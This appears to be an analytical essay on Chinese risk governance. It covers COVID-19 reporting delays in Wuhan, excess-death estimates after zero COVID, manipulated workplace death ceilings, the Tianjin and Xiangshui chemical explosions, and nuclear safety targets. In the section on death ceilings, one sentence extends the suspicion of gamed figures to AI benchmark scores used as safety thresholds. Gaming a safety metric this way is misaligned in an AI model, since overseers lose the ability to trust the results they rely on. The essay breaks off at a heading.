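After SARS, the government had spent 700 million yuan on a network through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so China didn't depend on village surveys to detect epidemics. Yang and Li (2024), in *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*, say that the network linked every local CDC and 98 percent of medical institutions above the county level. Bad news ordinarily passes through the county, city and provincial governments, any of which can hold it back, and the network was meant to bypass them.

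The network's weakness was that it relied on a list of notifiable diseases. Doctors had to report patients who met the diagnostic criteria the authorities had set for each disease, but a new disease has no criteria. *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China* describes a rule that hospitals report serious illnesses of unknown cause within two hours, by telephone or fax. Yang and Li, however, find no provision on reporting new diseases in the infectious disease law then in force, and say that the system expected doctors to establish the cause first. Doctors diagnosed the early COVID-19 cases as ordinary viral pneumonia, which is common every year, and the network raised no alarm. The government added COVID-19 to the network only on 20 January 2020, according to *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks*.

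The law was also unclear about who could warn the public. Under the infectious disease law, only the national health authority and provincial governments could issue an alert, while the Emergency Response Law also gave that power to county governments. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said that as a local official he could disclose information only after his superiors authorised it. Yang and Li consider his conduct reasonable under these rules. They explain that the law treated a warning as a political judgement because a false alarm could cause panic and economic loss.

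### Wuhan in January 2020

The system needed doctors to report unusual cases, and at first they did. On 26 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital, noticed four unusual cases of pneumonia, and she reported them to the city's CDC the next day. By 5 January, the city's health commission had confirmed 59 patients with unexplained pneumonia, according to *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China*.

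Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reports, from internal bulletins, that the national CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals across the country. Officials in Wuhan would confirm a case only after a positive test and genetic sequencing in Beijing, and medical staff had to report to their supervisors before telling anyone higher. On 2 January, national television had reported that eight doctors were punished for "rumor-mongering". Two teams of experts from Beijing looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people who had visited one seafood market, and found no clear sign that the virus passed between people. On 6 January the leader of the first team said there was "absolutely no chance" of the disease spreading widely through holiday travel. A planner who took Xi's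 formula literally would have started by assuming that the disease could spread widely that way.

The leadership changed its view after Thailand found a case on 13 January. The next day the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that this was the most severe challenge since SARS. Under the memo of the meeting, every locality had to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the CDC began its highest-level emergency response internally, and the commission sent out 63 pages of confidential instructions. That same day the head of the CDC's emergency centre said on television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

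Xi first spoke publicly about the virus on 20 January. Using internal documents and experts' later estimates, Associated Press reported that more than 3,000 people caught it during the days of silence. By then, officials were privately assuming the worst case while telling the public something close to the best case. In February, Xi said he had led the response since 7 January, according to Macau Daily Times. He presumably meant this as evidence of vigilance, but it also implies that the leadership was involved for nearly two weeks before it warned the public.

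On 23 January the authorities closed Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people, and confined residents to their homes. By 18 March the country was reporting no new local infections.

### How much the timing mattered

Lai and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Nature* in 2020. They used a standard epidemic model that moves people between four groups (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed). They fitted it to Chinese cities using mobile phone location data and records of how long after falling ill patients were diagnosed. They reran the simulation without some of the measures, or with the measures starting on different dates. Without any of the measures, China would probably have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February, according to China Daily's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions reduced COVID-19 cases in China, experts say* (2020).

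The newspaper's report omits the same model's implications for delay. An American review of the study, Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, reports that starting the measures one week later would have tripled the number of infections. At that rate of growth, starting them a week earlier would have cut infections to about a third. The Associated Press cites a matching estimate, from a paper it doesn't name, that a warning a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds. If growth had been steady, acting two weeks earlier would have prevented almost nine in ten cases.

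These results come from a model, and the reviewers list several weaknesses. China introduced its measures almost simultaneously, so the model can't cleanly separate their effects. It assumes that a patient infects nobody after detection, which overstates the benefit of testing and isolation. It also implies that China detected more than half of all infections, which is probably too many. The ranking of the measures is still informative. Finding and isolating cases early, which had failed in Wuhan three weeks earlier, did the most to hold down the total. Travel bans between cities did the least, because the virus had already spread beyond Hubei when they began.

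### Did the order help or hinder?

A defender of the 2019 order can point to how quickly the government acted after the teleconference of 14 January. Within ten days it had distributed test kits, told hospitals to open fever clinics, trained staff and closed Wuhan, a city larger than London. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, said that even if the leaders had not said the right thing, "they were doing the right thing", and he didn't find the delay in telling the public unreasonable. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, noted that health officials who raise the alarm too early can lose the credibility they need later. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* reports that an independent panel found the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully. China's representatives replied at the World Health Organization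 that it had closed Wuhan when only four other countries had reported cases, seven cases in total, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

This is good evidence that the Chinese state could move quickly, but much weaker evidence that bottom-line thinking was the cause. The network, the fever clinics and the memory of 2003 all came from SARS, and the power to confine ten million people came from the political system. New Zealand, which has no such maxim, also suppressed the virus in 2020.

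Critics of the order look at the weeks before 14 January and argue that making every official answerable for risk taught officials to avoid finding any. Yang and Li, who are broadly favourable to the Chinese response, write that local officials facing an uncertain illness pass on good news and withhold bad news because they fear punishment. Reporting upwards doesn't protect them either, since superiors may see it as an attempt to hand over responsibility, which the fourth mechanism forbids. Daniel Mattingly, a scholar of Chinese politics at Yale, told the Associated Press that Xi's tighter rule had raised the stakes for officials and made bad news harder to report. Wuhan and Hubei were also holding their annual political meetings during the days without new cases.

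This reading also has gaps. Nobody has established whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. The experts from Beijing made a scientific mistake and perhaps a political one. The fear of reporting bad news is much older than the 2019 order, and it also affects mines and factories. China had reacted more slowly to SARS, long before Xi took power. The order can't have created the problem and certainly didn't solve it, but it may have made it worse.

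The two readings mostly describe different stages of the same epidemic. Local officials took a personal risk by raising the alarm before the leadership recognised the danger, and by doing too little afterwards. Xi's old rule for typhoons, that nine wasted precautions in ten are acceptable, only works if officials don't suffer for ordering the wasted ones. In Wuhan, doctors and city officials bore the risk of raising a false alarm, while the whole country would have benefited from a correct one.

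The government's reform plans support this diagnosis. In drafts of a revised infectious disease law, published in 2020 and 2023, it proposed letting county governments issue warnings and requiring hospitals to report new diseases online within two hours. Local authorities could impose quarantine on suspicion, though under the 2023 draft higher authorities could overrule them. The government also proposed rewarding people who report outbreaks and exempting them from liability. Chen's account of the four mechanisms includes none of these protections.

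In February 2020, Hart and Link of the Center for American Progress argued more cynically that an order covering every conceivable risk would give Xi political cover, because he could say that he had foreseen the disaster and that his subordinates had failed to prepare. Beijing did remove local officials, and sent Chen Yixin himself to Wuhan. Whether or not Xi intended this, his 2019 speech is little evidence that he foresaw the virus, because a warning about every risk would have fit any disaster.

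### Three years of zero COVID

After the Wuhan outbreak, China kept trying to interrupt transmission completely. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review covering four countries, lists stay-at-home orders, electronic health passes, testing of entire cities and contact tracing by satellite positioning among China's measures. By the end of 2020 China had reported 4,791 deaths, or about three per million people. The policy's bottom line was a limit on infections, which was clear and which officials could monitor daily. Deaths were the harm that mattered most, but in 2020 they rose and fell with infections.

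Vaccines and new variants weakened that link. By 14 January 2022, 1.22 billion people were fully vaccinated, according to a briefing by China's State Council (2022). At the same briefing, officials told areas with outbreaks to speed up screening and isolation, and other areas not to relax at all. The Omicron variant spread so easily that keeping infections near zero required ever larger lockdowns. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) describes the prolonged controls as costly and finally infeasible because they had severely damaged the economy and civil liberty.

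The government lifted the controls on 7 December 2022. Surveillance data suggest that about nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus between 16 December and 19 January. The authorities confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals up to 30 January, a figure which excludes deaths at home.

### Counting the deaths after the exit

China hasn't published national death records for December 2022 and January 2023, so researchers have had to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in those two months.

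They began with obituaries. Two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin publish a notice for every employee who dies, whether a professor or a librarian, working or retired. In Beijing, deaths in December were 403 percent above the expected number, and in January 56 percent above. The researchers then looked at searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for words such as "crematorium" and "funeral parlour". Searches and deaths had risen together in both places, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97, so the team used searches to estimate deaths everywhere else. If M is deaths as a multiple of the normal level and B is searches as a multiple of theirs, the formula for a province is

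M(province) − 1 = (M(reference) − 1) × (B(province) − 1) / (B(reference) − 1).

The reference area is the one with obituaries. The assumption implies that if searches in a province rose half as much as in the reference area, the proportional rise in deaths was also half as large. Excess deaths equal the expected number of deaths multiplied by M − 1. In Guangxi, for example, M was 1.77 and the expected number was 45,669, which gives about 35,000 excess deaths.

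The national figure depends on 203 obituaries and on the assumption that people in Guangxi search for crematoriums the same way people in Beijing do, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million. University staff are older than the general population, which could push the estimate up, but also better off, which could push it down. Search terms unrelated to death did not show the same surge, so a general rise in internet use probably doesn't explain the result.

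Other teams have reached lower totals. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies, four of which gave figures for the country or its cities. Huang and colleagues estimated 713,000 excess deaths from search data alone. Raphson and Lipsitch estimated 917,000 in urban areas. Jha and colleagues, who surveyed families about deaths among their relatives, estimated 1.35 million. The estimates differ partly because the teams used different baselines for normal deaths. Huang and colleagues used 2018 and 2019 as their baseline and expected about 24,400 deaths a day, while Xiao and colleagues expected about 21,000 among people aged 30 and over. The reviewers judged all these studies to have a high risk of bias.

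They gave full marks only to two small studies that used official death records from Shanghai. One district recorded 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, 174 percent more than the expected 7,651. Xiao and colleagues had estimated an excess of 176 percent for Shanghai as a whole. The two figures cover different periods and age groups, and they do not show what happened in poorer provinces, but their similarity makes the higher estimates harder to dismiss. The excess deaths in that one district equal about a sixth of the official hospital toll for the whole country.

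Any exit from zero COVID would have let the virus in, and some of the people who died would also have died after a gradual exit, so these totals do not measure how many people died because the exit was abrupt. They also do not show that zero COVID failed. Using the same search method, Huang and colleagues found about 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022, twice their estimate for the wave that followed. If that is roughly right, the policy prevented or postponed many deaths before it ended.

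### Was there a plan for the worst case?

Cai and colleagues published a model of the worst case in May 2022, seven months before the exit. In it, an unchecked Omicron wave killed 1.55 million people in mainland China over six months. They also recommended a scheduled reopening and described how to do it safely. The forecasting company Airfinity projected between 1.3 and 2.1 million deaths if the government ended the policy suddenly. The forecast death tolls were of the right order of magnitude, but the real wave lasted about two months instead of six, which left hospitals less time. Leung and colleagues released a third set of projections on 14 December, a week after the controls ended. By then the wave was a grey rhino, because scientists had already published estimates of its size and only its date had been uncertain.

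Preparations that match the forecasts are harder to find. The most important would have been protecting the old. Four-fifths of the Peking University employees who died in those two months were 85 or over. Two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, reduced deaths among people aged 80 and over by an estimated 55 percent, and the Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron. The government had authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. It also removed the controls all at once, so hospitals had no limited first stage in which to learn how many beds they would need.

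China did have some medical capacity. Officials said at a State Council (2023) press conference on 14 January 2023 that larger hospitals were running 16,400 fever clinics and local ones another 43,100. Patients had made 2.87 million visits on the busiest day, 23 December, sixteen days after the exit. The leadership may also have had unpublished forecasts and plans. But a government prepared for the exit would have vaccinated old people before the wave, and at that press conference, three weeks after the peak, the health commission's spokesman was still calling for more of them to get their shots.

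## Workplace deaths and chemical explosions

Officials have been accountable for an annual count of workplace deaths since 2004, much as they were for a daily count of infections under zero COVID. Workplace safety therefore provides a much longer record of what they do when their careers depend on keeping a number below a limit.

Before 2004, the Party promoted provincial and city officials largely for economic growth. The economist Raymond Fisman recalls in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview about his research, that a Chinese worker was then more than ten times as likely to die on the job as an American or English worker. Under public pressure, the central government set a national target for reducing deaths and divided it among the provinces, giving each a "death ceiling" for the year. In Fisman's illustration, 1,300 deaths in a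 province would not hurt its leaders' prospects, but with 1,301 they would probably not be promoted again. Some provinces extended this pressure to city officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules.

### Thirteen hundred deaths, but not 1,301

Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the programme in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2017. They compared the deaths that each province reported with its ceiling:

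r = reported deaths / death ceiling.

A province met its target if r was 1 or less. Provinces' results bunched at exactly 1 and just under it, and their number dropped sharply just above 1. If officials had recorded every death honestly, about as many provinces should have finished slightly above 1 as slightly below. The drop was absent from the running totals even at the end of the third quarter, so it arose in the last months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the target.

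Chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a province is on course for exactly 1,300 deaths, 325 of them between October and December. If the deaths are independent, the count for that quarter will typically differ from 325 by about 18 (the square root of 325), and the province will exceed 1,300 about as often as it falls short. Officials could honestly reduce the count by closing dangerous mines in December, which would also produce a break only at the end of the year. But it's hard to see how they could control real accidents precisely enough to stop so many provinces just short of the limit.

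Fisman and Wang therefore think it highly likely that officials manipulated the reports. Fisman claims only that officials found some way to adjust the figures, not that deaths went unreported. He compares this with the Chicago police reclassifying homicides as deaths from natural causes, which newspapers exposed. Deaths should be harder to fudge than most measures, so he would worry more about measures such as exam results. The same suspicion applies to the benchmark scores that some AI developers use as safety thresholds.

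The bunching is poor evidence of how safe Chinese workplaces became. A province that cut its deaths from 2,000 to 1,310 and then reclassified ten would report 1,300 deaths, the same as a province that still had 2,000 and reclassified 700. Nationally, reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or roughly 8 percent a year, which is about what the ceilings required. Provinces with safety incentives for city officials reported larger falls, but those incentives could have improved safety, encouraged reclassification or both.

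### The official totals

The national figures look impressive, but they count different things in different years.

| Year | Official deaths | Average per day | Accidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 139,393 | 382 | All, including ordinary road accidents |
| 2008 | 91,172 | 249 | All, including ordinary road accidents |
| 2015 | over 66,000 | 181 | All, including ordinary road accidents |
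| 2019 | about 30,000 | 81 | Those in production and business |
| 2020 | about 27,000 | 75 | Those in production and business |
| 2023 | about 21,000 | 58 | Those in production and business |

The 2008 figure comes from Price in International Coal News, and the 2015 figure from the South China Morning Post. About four in five of the 2008 deaths happened on the roads, although both sources call the deaths they count work-related or workplace deaths. In 2016 the safety regulator stopped counting accidents outside production and business, and the total fell by more than a third in one year, to a little over 40,000. Comparing 2002 with 2023 without allowing for this change greatly overstates the improvement.

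The later figures are better for comparing recent years. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong workers' rights group that often criticises the government, gives the daily average for 2020 in *Work safety* (2021) and calls China "undeniably a safer place to work than it was a decade ago". It adds that many employers still put production and profit well above safety.

Coal mining deaths are a better test than the national total, which includes road accidents. About 5,000 people a year were dying in China's mines around 2000, and 573 died in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Miners rescued*. Geng and Saleh (2015), in *Challenging the emerging narrative*, found significant underreporting and warned that official coal deaths might be too low by a factor of five. Underreporting on that scale wouldn't by itself cancel the trend. If officials had missed four deaths in five throughout,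 the proportional fall would be unchanged. Even if the older figure were accurate and the true toll in 2020 were five times the official one, deaths would still have fallen from 5,000 to 2,865, or by 43 percent. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, similarly concludes that the remarkable improvement in the official data is almost certainly real.

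The cause of the decline in deaths is harder to settle. Han Dongfang, the director of China Labour Bulletin, told The Christian Science Monitor that safety monitoring "has not changed at all". He credited imported coal, lower domestic production and the closure of small mines, which had the worst records. China shut 1,054 small coal mines in 2008 alone. But it mined far more coal in 2020 than in 2000, and imports supplied less than a tenth of what it used, so lower output can't explain the long decline. Closing dangerous mines is also a safety policy, although it doesn't protect miners elsewhere. Wright attributes some of the improvement to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's finances, but considers state policy central to at least its speed and size.

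The ceilings may well have contributed to this, but they can't be credited with all of it. The central government was closing mines and tightening enforcement at the same time, and every province had a ceiling, so there were no provinces without one to compare against.

### Xi's red line

In 2011 the State Council reported that accidental deaths had fallen by about 10,000 a year over the previous five years. It also admitted that the country had not yet brought the worst accidents under effective control. On 3 June 2013 a fire and explosion at a poultry plant in the north-eastern province of Jilin killed 121 people and injured 76, according to the State Council's official investigation report, *吉林省长春市宝源丰禽业有限公司“6·3”特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2013).

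Three days after the fire, Xi, who was abroad, issued an instruction on workplace safety, which appeared in English in Xinhua's *Never pursue development at cost of lives, Xi* (2013). He said that development must never come at the cost of people's lives and that this was "a red line that cannot be overstepped". In the Chinese text, reprinted by Tsinghua University, he also ordered departments to tell every region what had caused the recent accidents, carry out a thorough national inspection, and make the system of assigned responsibility work.

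The red line is hard to reconcile with the ceilings, because a ceiling of 1,300 permits a governor 1,300 deaths and Xi's sentence permits none. Xi can hardly have meant that every fatal accident crossed the line, since tens of thousands of people were dying each year and the economy kept running. A more workable reading is that officials and managers may not accept a known danger to life to save money or time. Because this rule is about decisions, an investigator can apply it before anybody dies, but only by finding out what people knew and why they went ahead.

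### Tianjin, August 2015

Ruihai International Logistics, a private company, stored dangerous goods in the port of Tianjin, near Beijing. It began handling flammable and toxic cargo on 4 June 2013, five weeks before it had any approval to do so. Xi issued his instruction two days later, but the inspection he ordered did not stop the company from handling the cargo.

The State Council's official investigation, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016), traces the Tianjin port explosions two years later to the company's nitrocellulose, a flammable material like cotton wool that workers must keep damp. Some of it dried out, probably because rough handling or poor seals had let the alcohol in the packaging evaporate. On 12 August 2015 the temperature reached 36°C, which can heat the inside of a shipping container to more than 65°C. The dry nitrocellulose decomposed, heated itself and caught fire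 at 22:51. The fire spread to containers of ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertilisers and explosives, and at 23:34 there were two explosions, 31 seconds apart. The second was equivalent to about 430 tonnes of TNT.

The explosions killed 165 people, 99 of them firefighters, and left 8 missing. The first commander to arrive had asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, but nobody on the site knew.

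There were plenty of limits. The distances in this table come from Xinhua (2015), whose reporters used an online map and visited the area. The rest of the table comes from the investigation.

| Limit | What the company did |
|---|---|
| No ammonium nitrate stored in the port | Held 800 tonnes |
| About 25 tonnes of potassium nitrate, by design | Held 1,343 tonnes |
| About 16 tonnes of sodium cyanide, by design | Held 680 tonnes |
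| About 50,000 tonnes of dangerous goods a year | Moved about 60,000 tonnes a month |
| Flammable containers stacked two high, other dangerous goods three | Stacked them four or even five high |
| At least 1,000 metres from public buildings and main transport routes | About 560 metres from housing and 630 from a railway station |
| No dangerous goods without a licence or approval | Operated for 11 months without either |

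An inspector could have found most of these breaches by measuring the site and checking the stock list. The investigators reviewed each approval to find out why nobody had acted. Ruihai's chairman had given money, shopping cards and rounds of golf to two port officials, one of whom issued five special approvals of a kind that no other company had ever received. A company that helped with the planning application changed "dangerous goods store" to "warehouse" on the form but left the original label on the attached plan. The port group's planners noticed the mismatch but still approved the application.

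Independent checks failed too. The rules forbid the same firm from assessing a project's safety both before construction and at completion, but one firm did both and concealed the main problems each time. The port's fire service visited Ruihai repeatedly but never entered the customs area of the yard, where the fire later started. The deputy head of the port's safety inspection station was also a manager at a logistics company in the port. Staff at the station learned that Ruihai was storing chemicals but didn't ask to see its licence.

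Ruihai obtained a full licence on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosion, so its paperwork was in better order that summer than it had been for most of the previous year.

Prosecutors and police took criminal measures against 25 officials and 24 employees of Ruihai and its contractors. The investigators recommended Party or administrative discipline for another 74 people, five of them at provincial or ministerial rank. In November 2016 courts sentenced 49 people, including Ruihai's chairman, who received a suspended death sentence. The investigators also criticised Tianjin's government for being clearly unprepared, in both thinking and capacity, for such a serious chemical fire. The city stored thousands of tonnes of hazardous chemicals, and bottom-line thinking is supposed to prevent this kind of failure to prepare.

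### A veto on promotion

In 2018 most provinces adopted a harsher "one-vote veto" rule, under which a major workplace accident disqualified the responsible officials from promotion whatever else they had achieved. Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou studied its effects in a 2025 working paper, which Stanford SCCEI summarises in *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*.

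The economists collected daily records from 276 cities for 2015 to 2022 and compared local government activity in the 28 days before and after each accident that killed three or more people. Before the reform, officials tried to make up for an accident. New company registrations rose about 9.7 percent, partly because officials hurried applications through, and environmental penalties rose about 2.8 percent. The new companies were smaller than usual, so officials were inflating the numbers to some extent, but monitored factories also emitted less sulphur dioxide. Younger mayors and those with better prospects tried hardest. After the reform, neither registrations nor penalties changed significantly following an accident.

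The evidence shows that officials stopped making an extra effort after an accident, but not that their work fell below its normal level. Stanford SCCEI goes further, describing the change as "lying flat", a Chinese expression for doing the minimum, and writing that officials abandoned effort across all their tasks. The rule still creates an incentive problem, because an official who has already received the worst penalty has nothing more to lose under it. The central government acknowledged in 2019 that overuse of vetoes was producing this kind of behaviour.

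Major accidents in the study fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and Stanford SCCEI credits the reform. The fall is too large to dismiss, but the 28-day comparisons measure how officials react to accidents, not whether the veto prevents them. The later years also include pandemic lockdowns, when many sites were idle. Because the veto applies from the third death, officials also have a strong reason to record only two. Researchers could look for an excess of accidents with exactly two deaths, as Fisman and Wang did at the ceiling.

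### Xiangshui, March 2019

A chemical plant exploded in Xiangshui county, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, on 21 March 2019, killing 78 people and severely injuring 76. The veto was already in force in most provinces, and Xi's seminar on major risks had taken place two months earlier. Caixin reporters who visited at the end of April found a crater 100 metres across, still filled with black, green and red liquid (*Xiangshui Chemical Factory’s Recipe for Disaster*, 2019).

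The cause resembled Tianjin's. Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019) reports that State Council investigators found that the owner, Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical, had illegally stored nitrified waste for long periods until it ignited by itself. They also found misconduct in the province's departments for emergency management, environmental protection, industry, market supervision and planning. With so many departments involved, each could treat the waste as mainly another department's responsibility.

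The plant was a known danger, since national inspectors had listed 13 safety hazards there in February 2018. In the language of Xi's seminar, it was a grey rhino. The officials responsible for it risked their careers under the veto, but they still left the waste where it was. Police detained company managers within days of the explosion, Kan reported in *China's latest chemical plant explosion was avoidable*, and courts in Jiangsu sentenced 53 people in November 2020.

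In response, the Wujin National High-Tech Zone, an industrial district elsewhere in Jiangsu, told its departments to hold to "red-line awareness" and "bottom-line thinking" and to treat safety as a political responsibility. It then ordered immediate inspections of chemicals, dust, confined spaces, building sites, gas, fire precautions, special equipment and road traffic. China Daily (2019) reported that in November the State Council announced a nationwide inspection of dangerous chemicals after finding that local authorities had failed to punish violations of the law. Inspections can find illegal storage, but inspectors who must cover eight kinds of hazard at once may not look closely at any of them.

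China has since strengthened the rules. The Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law, which the national legislature adopted on 27 December 2025, cites holistic national security and makes whoever manages an industry also responsible for its safety. But it leaves the disposal of waste chemicals to environmental law. Responsibility for waste like the material that exploded at Xiangshui therefore remains divided between safety and environmental regulators, who will have to cooperate better than they did in Jiangsu.

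### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

In 2015, accidents of all kinds killed an average of 181 people a day in China. The Tianjin explosions that year left 173 people dead or missing, about as many as accidents killed on an average day. An official who tracked only the annual total would have had no warning of the explosions and would barely have noticed their effect on it afterwards.

When accidents are frequent, officials have enough data to judge safety measures. In a province with 1,300 deaths a year, the count typically varies by about 36 by chance alone. A programme that prevents one death in ten lowers it by 130, so officials can see within a year or two whether the programme works, provided that they record deaths honestly. They can also compare mines to learn which precautions help, and drop the others.

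Disasters on the scale of Tianjin are too rare to show quickly whether new rules work. Suppose the country has a one-in-twenty chance of such an explosion each year, and new rules cut it to one in forty. The chance of a decade without an explosion rises from about 60 to 78 percent. Since a quiet decade is likely either way, it is weak evidence that the rules worked. The feedback is weaker still for a single official. If a warehouse in the city has a one-in-a-hundred chance of exploding each year, a mayor who tolerates it for a four-year term has a 96 percent chance of leaving office without a disaster. The mayor may also have gained jobs and tax revenue from the warehouse. Even severe punishment is a weak deterrent at those odds, which may be why the veto seems to have been more effective against accidents in general than against the largest ones.

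Coal-mine gas explosions fall between the two. Seven gas accidents killed 30 people in 2020, down from about 27 accidents and 118 deaths in 2019, according to figures in China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020*. The year 2020 was also the first since 1949 without a gas accident in the highest official category, which covers accidents that kill about 30 people or more. Small and large gas explosions have much the same causes, so a mine manager who prevents the small ones is also helping to prevent the large ones. At Ruihai's yard, by contrast, a manager could have prevented every fall and forklift injury without moving any of the ammonium nitrate.

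Where deaths can't provide the warning, officials have to limit the conditions that make a disaster possible, such as how many tonnes a warehouse holds or how far it is from the nearest flats. Inspectors can check those every week. Tianjin had such limits, but they failed because the people checking them had taken bribes, worked for the port or never went inside. Later disasters suggest that inspection and enforcement are still the weak point. In February 2023 the side of an open-pit coal mine collapsed in Inner Mongolia and killed 53 people. According to the Huainan Emergency Management Bureau's *内蒙古阿拉善新井煤业有限公司露天煤矿“2·22”特别重大坍塌事故* (2024), investigators blamed slopes cut higher and steeper than the approved design, an unqualified contractor and lax enforcement. After a building fire in Xinyu, in the southern province of Jiangxi, in January 2024, the State Council's *江西新余佳乐苑临街店铺“1·24”特别重大火灾事故调查报告*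 (2024) records that officials had carried out fire inspections and safety campaigns only for form's sake and had repeatedly missed the same hazards.

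## Nuclear power after Fukushima

Nuclear power has the most exact bottom lines of any field in which Chinese officials use the term. Engineers have turned the demand that a catastrophe must not happen into wall heights, pump capacities and annual accident probabilities. Most of these methods come from international practice rather than from Xi's maxim. China's cabinet approved the main targets in principle in May 2012, in response to the Fukushima accident and before Xi became general secretary.

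### The accidents a plant must withstand

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The running reactors shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep cooling it. A tsunami 14 to 15 metres high then flooded the backup power supplies and the equipment that carried heat away to the sea (Yang, Li and Chai, *Status and Perspective of China's Nuclear Safety Philosophy and Requirements*, 2022). Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen exploded and radioactive material escaped.

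The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. A flood of a stated height is one kind of design-basis accident, which a nuclear plant must be designed to withstand within set limits. Others include a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one, the designer makes pessimistic assumptions, including the failure of a safety component, and shows that the plant would stay within the limits. Designers need such a list because they can't design for everything, but a plant may have little protection against anything worse than the accidents on the list.

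China's 1991 design code left out "extremely unlikely" events, apart from a separate clause on severe accidents. It also left out events that would wreck the whole site and that nobody could guard against. The 2016 code narrowed this gap by adding "design extension conditions", such as several safety systems failing together. If the fuel stays intact in such an accident, nobody at the edge of the plant's exclusion area may receive more than 10 millisieverts of radiation, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. If the core melts, the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) must hold.

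Plants also rely on defence in depth, a series of protections that each work if the previous one fails. An official Chinese text reposted by the education website Koolearn (2022) lists five layers. The first two are sound design and construction, and operating rules for catching faults early. The next three are safety systems for design-basis accidents, equipment for handling a core melt and emergency measures outside the plant.

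Multiple levels of protection work well only if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million if their failures are unrelated. If one flood would disable all three, the risk of losing them together is at least the risk of that flood. The 2016 code therefore requires the levels to be as independent as practicable. Yang and colleagues note that full independence is impossible because the reactor vessel and the containment each serve several levels.

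Some Chinese rules still assume a smaller accident than Fukushima. Chinese sites usually have four to six reactors, but the requirements for portable pumps and generators let a plant plan for accidents at only two reactors at once, while Fukushima had accidents at three. Yang and colleagues, two of whom work at the regulator's technical centre, argue that Chinese sites face very little risk from extreme natural events and could borrow equipment from nearby plants and rescue centres. They still list the amount of portable equipment as an open problem. Taken literally, extreme-case thinking would require planning for simultaneous accidents at every reactor on a site.

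### What the targets allow

Engineers estimate the risk of a core melting by identifying the sequences of failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail one time in a thousand, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one melted core in 200,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives the core damage frequency. The large release frequency counts only the sequences in which a large amount of radioactive material also escapes.

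Under the 2012 plans, as Yang and colleagues report them, new Chinese designs had to meet two limits for each reactor:

- a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000;
- a large release frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in a million.

For plants built after 2015, designers also had to try to "practically eliminate" large radioactive releases, and the 2016 code made practical elimination a requirement. In its guidelines for the Hualong One, China's main reactor design, the regulator added a supporting test that the chance of such a release be below one in ten million (10⁻⁷) a year.

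The regulators of China, Britain, Argentina and South Africa explain the term "practical elimination" in MDEP's *Common Position Addressing the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety for HPR1000* (2026), a joint statement on the Hualong One. An event counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if experts have high confidence that it is extremely unlikely, so its probability need not be zero. The rule covers large releases, for which limited measures outside the plant would not protect people and the environment, and early releases, which happen too fast for measures such as evacuation to be fully effective.

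The four regulators add that, besides a low probability, the designer must show which equipment prevents the release and that it works. Otherwise, designers could meet a purely probabilistic floor by changing an assumption in a calculation. For example, if a core melted at high pressure, molten fuel could spray out of the vessel and overheat the containment, so the Hualong One has a dedicated system for lowering the pressure first. Other devices remove hydrogen before it can explode.

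The regulators check the total frequency of serious accidents as well as the frequency of each category, because small frequencies add up. MDEP lists ten categories of accident that could cause an early or large release. If each had a frequency just under 10⁻⁷, the total would be about 10⁻⁶, the whole allowance for large releases.

Estimates for the newest designs are well below the limits. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reviewed a British version of the Hualong One and reported a core damage frequency of 3.85 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about 26 times lower than the Chinese limit. But that figure covers only accidents that start inside the plant, and the Fukushima accident began with an earthquake and a tsunami.

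### From one reactor to a fleet

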